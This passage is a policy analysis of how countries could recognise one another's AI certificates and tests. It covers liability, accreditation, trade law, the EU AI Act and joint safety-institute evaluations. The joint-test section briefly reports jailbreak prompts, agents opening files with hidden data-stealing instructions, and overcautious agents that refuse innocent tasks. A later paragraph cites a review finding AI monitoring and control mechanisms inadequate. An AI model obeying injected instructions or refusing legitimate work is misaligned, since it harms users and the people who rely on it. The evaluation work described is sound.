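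A company that can't pay for the harm it might cause has less reason to prevent it. Suppose a start-up with assets of €10 million has a 1 per cent chance of causing a €100 million loss, and could remove the danger for €500,000. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss of €1 million, so it is worth buying. But the start-up can lose only the €10 million it has, so its expected loss is €100,000, and it saves money by doing nothing. A stricter liability rule would not change that calculation.

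When a company cannot pay damages, claimants can sometimes recover them from a richer defendant. Families who sued Character.AI also sued Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle several of the cases. A manufacturer's bankruptcy can likewise make its auditor the main target, as when PIP's patients sued TÜV Rheinland.

Compulsory insurance is more dependable. American nuclear operators must buy private cover and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these would provide about $16 billion. In return, the law caps the operators' liability. The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance, but it allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

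A policy also has to cover the place where the harm happens. PIP's liability insurance covered only injuries in France. A German patient argued that this limit was unlawful discrimination, but in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the EU treaty's general ban on nationality discrimination didn't apply. The dispatch service should therefore check that the emergency-call company's insurance pays for deaths in the service's own country.

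## How one country comes to accept another's assurance

Suppose a laboratory in the emergency-call company's home country has tested the software thoroughly, and a certifier there has audited the company. The authorities in the dispatch service's country could accept all, some or none of this work. Their decision depends partly on how good the work was, but mostly on what the two countries have agreed about standards, assessors and law.

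### Five meanings of interoperability

Officials often use "interoperability" for any arrangement that spares companies duplicate work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. Its examples include national policies that follow an international code of conduct and countries that write the same standards into their regulations. The term is broad enough to cover at least five arrangements, which save companies very different amounts of work.

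| Arrangement | Work the company avoids repeating | Work it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Explaining what it means by "audit" or "critical call" | Everything else |
| Mapped requirements | Working out which of its documents bear on each foreign requirement | Filling the gaps and proving that it meets each requirement |
| Common standards | Designing a second set of procedures or tests | Possibly a second assessment, by a local assessor |
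| Acceptance of foreign test results | The second assessment | Meeting the foreign country's own requirements |
| Acceptance of foreign rules as equivalent | Adapting the software to a second set of requirements | Satisfying the buyer, and answering for any harm under local law |

People most often confuse accepting test results with accepting rules. Suppose the home country allows one misranked critical call in 1,000, but the second country, where the dispatch service is, allows only one in 2,000. If the second country accepts foreign test results, the company's 3,000 calls without a mistake count as evidence there. But by the rule of three, the stricter limit requires 6,000 such calls, so the company has to test 3,000 more. If the second country accepts the home country's rules as equivalent, the company can sell the software there without more testing.

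Countries rarely accept each other's rules, but Australia and New Zealand have done so for most goods since 1998. *Contribution of mutual recognition to IRC* (Pelkmans) examines their arrangement alongside the EU's internal market. EU countries can go further than most because they share a court and a body of law that overrides their own. The House of Commons Library (2018) reports that Michel Barnier, the EU's negotiator when Britain was leaving, said there could be no mutual recognition of standards without that shared court and law.

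The EU's agreements with other countries usually recognise assessors. Under the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* with the United States, each side accepts assessments by the other's bodies, provided they assess products against the importing side's requirements. The EU's 1998 agreement with Canada, since replaced by a trade agreement, expressly ruled out mutual acceptance of standards or technical regulations (Lexaris, *Agreement on mutual recognition between the European Community and Canada*).

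### The chain of trust behind a certificate

A foreign regulator that receives a certificate for the emergency-call software did not see the tests and has probably never heard of the laboratory. Its confidence in the certificate depends on a chain of people and institutions.

| Link | What it contributes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test method | A definition of a misranked call and a way to count them | It suits only the callers at home |
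| Assessor | Competent and impartial use of the method | It wants to keep the client |
| National accreditation body | A check on the assessor, including visits to watch it work | It sees only a small sample of that work |
| Peer review | A check on the accreditation body by its counterparts abroad | Reviewers go easy on colleagues who will later review them |
| Regulator | A decision to rely on the result | Its own law forbids it |

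Nobody above the assessor retests the software. If the assessor's test leaves out callers who speak through an interpreter, the certificate will provide no evidence about how the software works for them, even if every later check succeeds.

Until the end of 2025, two organisations coordinated the peer review. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered the certification of management systems, products and people. To join, an accreditation body had to pass a peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for such bodies. Members then treated one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own. Without a shared arrangement, 100 accreditation bodies would need 4,950 bilateral agreements to recognise one another.

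Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both organisations on 1 January 2026. Its single recognition arrangement covers everything the two earlier ones did. Existing accreditations remain valid during the change, and regional groups of accreditation bodies continue to support the peer evaluations.

The system is now extending to AI. Before UKAS accredits a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, its assessors watch the certifier's auditors at work. In 2025 they were doing this in Britain, the United States, China and India. By September of that year, seven certifiers were close to accreditation and 12 more had pending applications. Recognition applies to particular kinds of work, so a foreign buyer needs to check that the certifier's accreditation covers AI management systems and not just, for example, food safety or environmental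 management.

### Accredited but not authorised

UKAS sums up the principle of the global arrangements as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Accreditation bodies accept one another's work on this basis, and so do many private buyers. But a regulator has to apply its own country's law, which may require assessors to be designated by a government. *MRA Switzerland*, a page from the Swiss economic affairs office (SECO), treats designation as a separate step that may require accreditation first.

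When the United Kingdom left the EU's single market at the end of 2020, British assessors lost their status as notified bodies and could no longer issue the certificates that EU law requires, although their staff, methods and accreditation had not changed. Several kept their EU business by having subsidiaries in EU countries designated instead.

A treaty can give accreditation legal force. DFAT's *A-EU FTA Annex 8-A Conformity Assessment*, an annex to the trade agreement between Australia and the EU, provides for the acceptance of reports from assessors in the EU whose accreditation body belongs to the ILAC or IAF arrangements "or their successors". The commitment should therefore carry over to the new organisation. Australia may still require its own final approval of electrical products, so a manufacturer whose report is accepted avoids a second test but may still have to submit a second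 application.

### World Trade Organization rules

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* encourages members to accept foreign assessments but seldom forces them to. An importing country must accept the results of another member's assessment procedures "whenever possible", even if those procedures differ from its own, but only if it is satisfied that they give equivalent assurance. It can ask for consultations first, and can choose to accept results only from assessors that the exporting country has designated.

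Similarly, the treaty requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign rules as equivalent, but they don't have to agree.

Other provisions place firmer limits on governments:

- They must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health.
- They may not make an assessment stricter than they need for adequate confidence, given the risks.
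- They must give foreign suppliers access to assessment on terms no less favourable than domestic suppliers get.
- When a product changes after approval, they must limit the new assessment to what they need to establish that it still conforms.

The emergency-call company could benefit most from the limit on reassessment, because it changes its software every few weeks. The duty to use international standards would help it less. If the company argued that the EU should have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 instead of writing its own AI standards, the EU could reply that a management-system standard is an inappropriate way to protect people from a faulty product.

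The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to take accreditation into account as an indication that an assessor is competent, but does not require them to accept the assessor's results. ILAC's *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* overstates the treaty's effect by interpreting it as recognising ILAC's own arrangement. The treaty is older than that arrangement, which began in 2001.

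The treaty excludes the specifications that public bodies write for their own purchases, so the dispatch service can demand that the emergency-call software be tested on 3,000 local calls without justifying the demand under these rules. A separate agreement on government procurement may limit such demands, but only for the countries and purchases it covers. The treaty also applies to products rather than services, and software that runs on the company's own servers may count as a service. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) lists whether AI fits the treaty at all as an unresolved question, although governments already notify the treaty's committee of AI regulations. If the company thinks a country has broken the rules, it cannot bring a case itself and must persuade its own government to do so.

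### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, an assessor established outside the EU may do the work of a notified body only if its country has concluded an agreement with the EU. The assessor must also either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. It would apply the EU's requirements rather than its own country's, because it would be doing a notified body's work.

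Article 39 matters to companies whose products need a notified body, such as a foreign maker of emotion-recognition software. Without an agreement, that company has to use an assessor established in the EU, no matter how many tests a laboratory at home has done. The emergency-call company does not need Article 39, because it can assess its own software from anywhere.

*Recital 127*, in the Act's introduction, links this arrangement to the EU's World Trade Organization commitments and urges the European Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements. As of December 2026, no such agreement appears to cover assessments under the AI Act. In 2023 the Commission listed agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. An older OECD table of sectors covered by such agreements includes machinery, medical devices and telecommunications equipment,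 but not AI.

An agreement on medical devices would not automatically extend to the AI inside them. The Swiss agreement, for example, lists the laws that apply to each kind of product, so the two sides would have to add the AI Act to the list. In May 2026 the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* called for all future EU digital trade agreements to include cooperation between AI regulators. It also proposed a World Trade Organization working group on AI. These proposals concern dialogue and would not authorise foreign assessors.

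### Common Criteria: recognition up to a limit

Governments have long had an agreement for one kind of software assurance, evaluations under the Common Criteria. This international standard covers the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. Each evaluation has a level from 1 to 7, which grades the examination rather than the product, as an AI Assurance Level does. At level 2, evaluators study the product's design, repeat some of the maker's tests and look for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At level 4, they also examine source code.

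About thirty countries recognise one another's certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. The original version, from 2000, covered evaluations up to level 4. A narrower version replaced it in September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. Recognition now normally stops at level 2.

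A certificate can be recognised at a higher level only if it is based on a "collaborative protection profile", in which experts from several countries set out the security requirements for a type of product and how evaluators should test them. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, the arrangement covers certificates based on these profiles, which can include evaluation work up to level 4.

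Suppose two companies make firewalls, and evaluators examine both products at level 4. The first company wrote its own security requirements, so other members need only treat its certificate as level 2. The second used a collaborative profile, so other members recognise all the work that the profile calls for. A foreign buyer may still choose to rely on the first company's additional evaluation, but the arrangement gives the company no right to insist that the buyer do so.

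The members accept deeper evaluations from one another when a shared document specifies the work. Without one, deeper evaluation depends more on individual judgement, which an official in another country cannot easily check. Members of a smaller group can also trust one another more. A separate agreement among European countries recognised much higher levels of evaluation for smart cards and similar devices, where the members had experienced laboratories and common methods.

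A similar arrangement for AI might recognise a short, standardised test of emergency-call software but not a year-long audit of the company that made it. To extend recognition, the countries would need the equivalent of a collaborative profile, which might define a critical call, list the kinds of caller to include and set the size of the test. The Common Criteria used this approach for products much easier to specify than a language model.

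### Swiss medical devices: recognition that lapsed

For years, a Swiss manufacturer could have a medical device certified in Switzerland and sell it throughout the EU, because the two sides had equivalent laws and an agreement to recognise each other's certificates. On 26 May 2021, a new EU regulation on medical devices replaced the directives that the agreement referred to, but Switzerland and the EU had not updated the agreement.

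The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021), issued that day, set out the consequences:

- The EU no longer recognised existing certificates from Swiss assessors.
- New Swiss devices of medium or high risk needed a certificate from an assessor in the EU.
- Swiss manufacturers with certificates from EU assessors could keep them, but had to appoint a representative in the EU.

The cause of this was political, not a fault in a device or a mistake by an assessor. Switzerland had even revised its own law to keep it equivalent to the EU's, according to *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26 May 2021*, a page from the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic. But the EU had made a full update conditional on a broader treaty about Switzerland's access to its market, and the Swiss government abandoned the talks on that treaty on the same day.

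In its defence, the Commission argued that access to a single market requires common rules on matters such as state aid and dispute settlement, and that competition would be unfair without them. In March it had also offered a transition that would have kept existing certificates valid until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides did not agree on it in time. Patients and manufacturers had no control over the dispute that ended the arrangement, whatever the merits of the EU's position.

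In response, Switzerland continued to accept certificates from assessors in the EU. A country can therefore recognise foreign assurance without an agreement if it trusts the assessors and needs the products. Unilateral recognition helped Swiss hospitals obtain devices but did not help Swiss exporters.

Restoring the arrangement has taken years. Negotiators completed a new package in December 2024, and the Council of the EU approved signing it in February 2026. Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026) reports that signing was due in March, but that the package would take effect only after the Swiss parliament and, if there is a referendum, voters approve it.

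The Swiss case suggests that mutual recognition agreements need continual updating, because a change in either side's law can break them. The EU amended its AI Act less than two years after the Act entered into force, so an agreement on AI assessments would probably need a quick way to adopt such changes. It would also need a transition period to protect existing certificates when the two sides fail to agree. A dispatch service that relies on a foreign certificate should check which law the certificate refers to and whether that law is still in force.

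### What existing AI instruments do

Governments have agreed on several instruments for AI. Most help companies explain or organise their work, but none gives them the right to sell a product in another country.

In October 2023 the governments of Singapore and the United States published a "crosswalk", a table that matches parts of Singapore's AI Verify to parts of the voluntary framework for managing AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that covers 11 principles, including safety, fairness and accountability. Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the crosswalk as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, presents it as a step towards lower compliance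 costs.

NIST (2025) published a more detailed mapping for generative AI. If the emergency-call company had used AI Verify and an American customer asked about NIST's framework, the company could look up each of NIST's suggested actions and find the corresponding item in its own file. But the items often match only loosely. Seven of NIST's actions, on preparing for failures in systems bought from other companies, correspond to a single AI Verify item. A company could complete that item after taking only some of the seven actions.

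NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* warns that a listed mapping doesn't imply that either framework fully covers the other. A mapping also contains no evidence about any particular company. Both frameworks are voluntary, so mapping one to the other creates no legal right or duty.

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are the only instruments here with the full chain of assessor, accreditation and peer review behind them. A company may be able to show one certificate to customers in many countries and avoid repeated audits of its management system. Regulators can treat the certificate as evidence, but it does not replace an assessment that their law requires.

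**The G7 reporting framework.** In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Through the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asks companies standard questions about how they follow the code and publishes their answers. The framework began in February 2025, and the first round produced 25 reports. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) introduced a simpler version with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it.

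By late November, the OECD had listed 60 reports, including repeat reports from the same organisations. They came from organisations as varied as Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD does not check the reports, and it states in a disclaimer that taking part neither certifies compliance with the code nor counts as compliance with any other framework. The reports are therefore first-party claims in a common format. The format makes companies easier to compare, and a company could give the same report to several foreign customers, but each customer would still need evidence that the report was true.

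**AI clauses in digital trade agreements.** da Fonseca Azevedo's 2024 survey found five trade agreements with provisions specifically on AI, four of them digital economy agreements. Most encourage governments to cooperate on frameworks for trustworthy AI. The UK-Singapore agreement is the most comprehensive, covering technical standards, algorithmic transparency and opportunities for joint testing. Joint tests could help each government learn how far to trust the other's assessors, but these clauses do not oblige a regulator to accept a foreign result.

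## Why mutual recognition is hard for AI

A government has little reason to repeat a foreign assessment if the new one would tell it almost nothing more. For the emergency-call software, that would be so if five premises held:

1. Both countries want to prevent the same harms.
2. Their tests measure the same thing.
3. Their assessors are equally reliable.
4. The dispatch service uses the same software that the assessor examined.
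5. Each country can check the other's assessments, and can stop accepting them if they prove unreliable.

An electric kettle comes close to satisfying all five premises. It can burn or electrocute people in the same ways everywhere, units are nearly identical, and a regulator with doubts can buy one and test it. AI products satisfy each premise less well, and general-purpose chatbots do worse than software with one narrow job.

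### Different harms to prevent

A company can learn more about what an assessor will look for from individual legal requirements than from broad descriptions of regional policy. For example, Kulothungan and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Adaptive AI Governance*, call American AI policy market-driven, European policy precautionary and Asian policy state-guided, but these labels are too broad for a company to predict what an assessor will check.

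| Law | Main concern | One requirement | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Product safety and fundamental rights | Examine training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Publish a plan for assessing and reducing the risk that a model contributes to an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Large frontier developers |
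| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Content and state security | Uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion of the state | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in China |

Only the EU requirement applies to the emergency-call software. An American audit of the language model inside it might provide strong evidence about the model's biological weapons risk, but none about whether the software misjudges callers with foreign accents.

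Two governments may want opposite behaviour from the same chatbot. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document on testing chatbots. To pass, a chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it should answer. The questions it should refuse include some that challenge the political system, and a European regulator might see those refusals as a restriction on free expression.

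The aims do overlap. The Chinese document's 31 categories of risk include discrimination and invasion of privacy, which also concern the EU, and no government wants a chatbot to help terrorists build weapons. Countries could more easily recognise findings on these shared concerns than a general verdict that a model is safe.

### Three joint tests

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to develop common ways of testing AI. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published three joint tests. It described the first as a proof of concept (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The second was meant to find out whether results change with the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

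| Results published | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | A pilot to work out how to test together |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore (data leaks and fraud), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | For leaks and fraud, two unnamed models | The behaviour of AI agents |

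*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the second test. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and people at the institutes judged the answers.

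On average, the judges accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The largest gaps were in jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. But on privacy, results were worse in English than in other languages, by up to 14 percentage points. A regulator therefore can't estimate how safe a model is in its own language by subtracting a fixed margin from an English test result.

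The choice of judge also mattered. The institutes had another AI model score the same answers, and its verdicts differed from the human judge's on 18.9 per cent of those in Japanese. The AI judge often passed answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, it passed advice on testing the DNA in a named person's hair, which the human judge rejected. Two countries could therefore test the same model with the same Japanese questions and reach different results if one used a human judge and the other used an AI judge.

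Literal translation also left English names in prompts, and the mixture of languages made them poorer tests. Some translated prompts were no longer valid tests because the law differed in the new country. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* expired in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035, so help with copying the poem could be harmless in Canada but unlawful in Britain.

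These results are tentative because most languages had a single run and few human judges. Repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the larger differences.

The third test showed that countries also have to agree on what counts as safe behaviour. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks on fraud and data leaks, which the same nine participants gave to AI agents in nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but the agent opened a file containing hidden instructions to steal data. Refusing counted as a pass on the malicious tasks and a failure on the innocent ones. A country that counted every refusal as safe would give an overcautious agent a much higher score.

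Agents use software tools, so the institutes also had to decide which parts of the tools' code to translate. They tried to follow programmers' normal practice in each language, since a fully translated tool might be unlike anything an agent would encounter in real use. The tools only simulated their effects, which prevented accidents but made the test less realistic.

Taking part in a joint test doesn't show that a country could repeat it alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did and found that those leading an exercise also ran the models, and that others sometimes did. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU was one of three members to run the cybersecurity tests. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools, translated material into Kiswahili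 and judged answers, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, did not take part in the third test.

### Foreign assessors and state secrets

A regulator may trust foreign assessors less than its own, even when both use identical tests. Suppose that one product in five has a serious fault and that assessors never fail a sound product. If they catch 90 per cent of the faulty ones, a product that passes has about a 2 per cent chance of being faulty. If they catch only half, the chance is about 11 per cent. A regulator that has supervised its own assessors for years may know roughly what share of faulty products they catch, but it may have to guess for assessors abroad.

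The exporting country also has reason to underestimate the risk, because it gains jobs and taxes when its companies sell more, while any deaths from a missed fault happen elsewhere. A licence from its government offers limited reassurance if that government wants the exports.

Aviation shows how quickly regulators can lose trust in each other's judgement. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after letting Boeing employees do much of the work, and regulators abroad relied heavily on its decision. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The EU's aviation regulator then insisted on its own review of the design, which it could do because it had engineers who understood flight controls. It let the aircraft return to service about two months after the FAA did.

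A government may be unwilling to show another country any evidence about the most dangerous AI capabilities. A report that a model can help with a particular step in making a pathogen is useful to a regulator, but also to someone planning an attack. If a model finds flaws in widely used software, the government's own intelligence agencies may want to exploit them before anyone else learns of them. Tests for knowledge of nuclear weapons are even harder to share because the correct answers may be classified. Test questions can also reveal which threats a government is most worried about.

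Governments may also hesitate to give foreign inspectors access to a model because they fear the same leaks that companies fear from auditors. The second joint test avoided this problem by using models that anyone could download, but the most capable models are rarely available that way.

A foreign regulator may receive only a statement that the risk is acceptable, without learning how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were or what threshold they used. Close allies may share more. Rivals could try to replace trust with technical checks, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty mechanisms for monitoring and controlling AI models in use and rated none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

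Governments agree most about preventing catastrophes such as biological attacks, but they can share the least evidence about those risks. They could easily share evidence about bias in hiring software, but they disagree more about what counts as unfair.

### The certified version and the local one

Audit conclusions go out of date even within one country, and waiting for another country to recognize them adds delay. If the emergency-call company releases a new version every three weeks and a foreign regulator takes 60 days to accept a certificate, the company will have released two newer versions by then.

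Customers also change the product, for example by training it further on local calls. Tests of a model alone miss risks from further training, standing instructions and filters, as Talita Dias points out in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a 2026 report for Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, universities and campaign groups. Developing countries are particularly exposed because their companies often build on open models from abroad.

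A model can become more capable even if nobody changes its weights. Ansari describes how developers and customers can get more from the same model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers or giving it tools and a memory. A certificate for a chatbot would therefore be weak evidence about an agent that someone later built from the same model.

One remedy is to approve a plan for changes as well as the current version. The plan would list the changes the company may make without a new certificate and the tests the software must pass after each one. In 2023, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published shared principles for such plans for machine-learning medical devices. If two countries accepted the same plan for the emergency-call software, a routine update wouldn't need a new decision in each. But the plan would bind only the company, so the dispatch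 service would still have to test its own changes.

### Which countries can check

Recognition is safer if a country can detect a bad certificate and act on it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses how well 24 countries were prepared to govern frontier AI. It was published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual conference hosted by the Chinese government. Qiao Qian and Zeng Yi, who work at Beijing institutions, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, and Chinese technology companies and foreign experts contributed.

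The researchers used public information up to 31 August 2026 to rate each country on 22 indicators, each with five tiers. The top two tiers meant "relatively stable arrangements". At most seven countries, fewer than 30 per cent, reached those tiers on the indicator that covers mutual recognition of certificates, cross-border disputes and enforcement.

That figure doesn't show how many countries accept foreign AI certificates. A country could reach the second tier without any recognition arrangement if it had taken part in a joint investigation, ruled on a foreign AI provider, and had either a complaints channel or a review of foreign services. A country whose accreditation body belonged to the global arrangements would be in the bottom tier if it had done nothing else on the list. The indicator also doesn't record whether those arrangements cover AI. The researchers counted an arrangement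 as missing if they found no public evidence of it, which may understate what secretive governments do.

Other indicators are better evidence of whether recognition could work. Only about a quarter of the countries had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, and fewer than 30 per cent had them for sharing risk information across borders. A country that doesn't collect reports of misranked calls won't discover that the certificate it accepted was wrong, and it can't warn anyone else.

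Countries with few assessors have the most to gain from recognition, because they don't have enough of them to repeat every test. Dias reports that India and Brazil initially allocated roughly $2 million and $7 million to AI trust and safety, while the UK's AI institute received $65 million in 2025. Certification bodies in many developing countries lack the staff to assess AI systems. These countries could accept competent foreign work on a product's general performance and save their own assessors for local problems.

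They could also lose a great deal, because a foreign test may miss the harm that matters most to them. A widely used bias test covers nine characteristics, including race, gender and religion, but not caste. Dias notes that Indian assessors therefore had to adapt it or write new tests. Recognition may also be one-sided. If a country accepts foreign certificates but richer countries don't accept its own, its assessors lose clients at home without gaining any abroad, and the country will find it harder to train people who could check foreign work. African evaluators already face a version of this problem. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that Africans often supplied the languages, data and tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the computers and access to models.

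Some obstacles are legal or political. According to Dias, US law generally stops American companies from giving foreign authorities the contents of users' communications, even with names removed, unless a suitable agreement is in place. A foreign regulator investigating a chatbot might therefore be unable to get the conversations it needs. Dias also warns that developing countries may fear retaliation if they regulate AI, since the EU's AI Act has already drawn threats of tariffs. A small country that depends on trade or aid might hesitate to reject a powerful neighbour's certificates, even if a treaty gives it the right to do so.

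Where testing products is too difficult, Dias suggests starting with companies' procedures and assessors' qualifications. This is affordable, but it leaves the biggest gap in the evidence poorer countries most need, which is how a product works for their own people. A short local test would help fill that gap. For example, the dispatch service's country could accept the foreign certificate for the basic software and require testing on a few hundred extra calls in languages that the foreign laboratory didn't test.

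### Does recognition favour the weakest regime?

Sceptics argue that companies will seek approval wherever it is easiest. Suppose three countries allow software to misrank one critical call in 500, one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 respectively, and each accepts products approved in the others. A company then has to meet only the weakest limit to sell in all three. The stricter countries' laws no longer protect anyone from imported software. Their own companies will complain about unfair competition, which gives their governments a reason to relax their own rules.

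Common rules don't remove the problem if assessors apply them differently. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company and asked European certifiers to approve a hip implant similar to one that had been recalled as dangerous. A certifier in Slovakia was willing to approve it, which would have allowed its sale throughout the EU. After this and the breast-implant scandal, the EU began sending joint teams from several countries to inspect certifiers.

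Faveri and colleagues say one benefit of making rules consistent is less shopping between regulators. This supports aligning rules before recognising them across borders, because recognising inconsistent rules would make such shopping more attractive.

Supporters of recognition can reply that a country can use foreign evidence without accepting the foreign verdict. Suppose a laboratory tests the emergency-call software on 20,000 critical calls from people who speak the local language and finds ten mistakes, a rate of 0.05 per cent. It also tests 1,000 calls made through an interpreter and finds ten more, a rate of 1 per cent. In the home country, only 2 per cent of critical callers use an interpreter, so the expected overall rate is about 0.07 per cent, and the software meets a limit of one in a thousand. If 20 per cent of callers in the dispatch service's country use an interpreter, the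 expected rate there is 0.24 per cent, more than twice the limit. That country would let in unsuitable software if it accepted the certificate, but it could use the laboratory's data to find the problem without running new tests.

This works only if the laboratory shares results for each kind of caller, the receiving country knows its own population, and people who use interpreters have similar difficulties in both countries. A country can also limit the damage by recognising findings on one narrow risk. For example, it might accept a foreign laboratory's finding that nobody can extract callers' addresses from the software, but make its own decision about ranking errors.

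These limits address much of the sceptics' case, but they also reduce the savings. A company could use the same data in several countries, but each country would still make its own decision instead of accepting a single certificate.

### Partial routes

| Route | What a country accepts from abroad | What it still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | An agreed procedure | Runs the tests and sets the limits |
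| Joint audits | One audit under the supervision of several regulators | Decides whether the findings satisfy its own law |
| Recognition by sector | Results or certificates for one type of product | Assesses everything outside that sector |
| Manchester Compact, as proposed | Common principles | Writes and enforces its own rules |

Shared methods require the least trust, and the joint tests have begun to produce them. They save little money, because each country still needs its own assessors and access to the model. But they make results comparable, which the other routes depend on. Qiao and colleagues recommend exchanging methods first, then running joint evaluations, and then gradually exploring the recognition of results.

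Joint audits already work for makers of medical devices. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run a programme in which one audit covers all five countries' quality-management requirements, and each regulator decides how to use the report. A similar audit could check whether the emergency-call company tests each release and records its incidents. It would save the company from answering the same questions five times, but it wouldn't show how well the software ranks calls in each country.

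Recognition by sector suits products whose failures are easy to define. Ambulance services in two countries could agree on what counts as a critical call and use hospital records to check. Under the Common Criteria, recognition similarly went deeper where members had agreed in detail how to test a type of product. A general-purpose model doesn't belong to one sector, so recognition by sector would cover the emergency-call software better than the language model inside it.

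On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a broader political agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could reach governments with very different aims. But the G20 decides by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. "Independent checks" could mean anything from a review by a consultant the company chooses to an inspection by a foreign government. A promise to disclose incidents might do more for recognition in the short term, because governments could act on a report of a dangerous failure even if they disagreed about how to test for it.

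### Why a foreign certificate doesn't bind a court

Suppose the dispatch service's country agrees to accept certificates from the company's home country, and a caller then dies after the software ranks their call low. The agreement requires the regulator to let the software onto the market. If the family sues, the court must still decide whether the software was defective or whether the company took reasonable care. The family had no part in the assessment and no chance to challenge its evidence. The certificate is also not a court judgment, so the rules against suing twice over the same dispute don't apply.

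The court will usually apply its own country's law. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the place where the harm occurred governs most injury claims. A special rule for defective products often leads to the law of the country where the victim lived. When judging a defendant's conduct, the court must consider the safety rules in force where the events behind the claim happened, but only as a matter of fact and as far as appropriate. The company can therefore use its home certificate as evidence of care, and the family can try to show that the test left out callers like theirs.

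Courts can disagree even when every country accepts the same certificate, as German and French courts did over TÜV Rheinland's audits of a breast-implant factory.

A legislature can let a certificate block some liability claims, as federal approval of certain medical devices does in the United States. A country could pass a similar statute for AI products with recognised foreign certificates. The protection would then come from that statute and apply only to claims under that country's law. Courts applying another country's law might treat the same certificate as just one piece of evidence.
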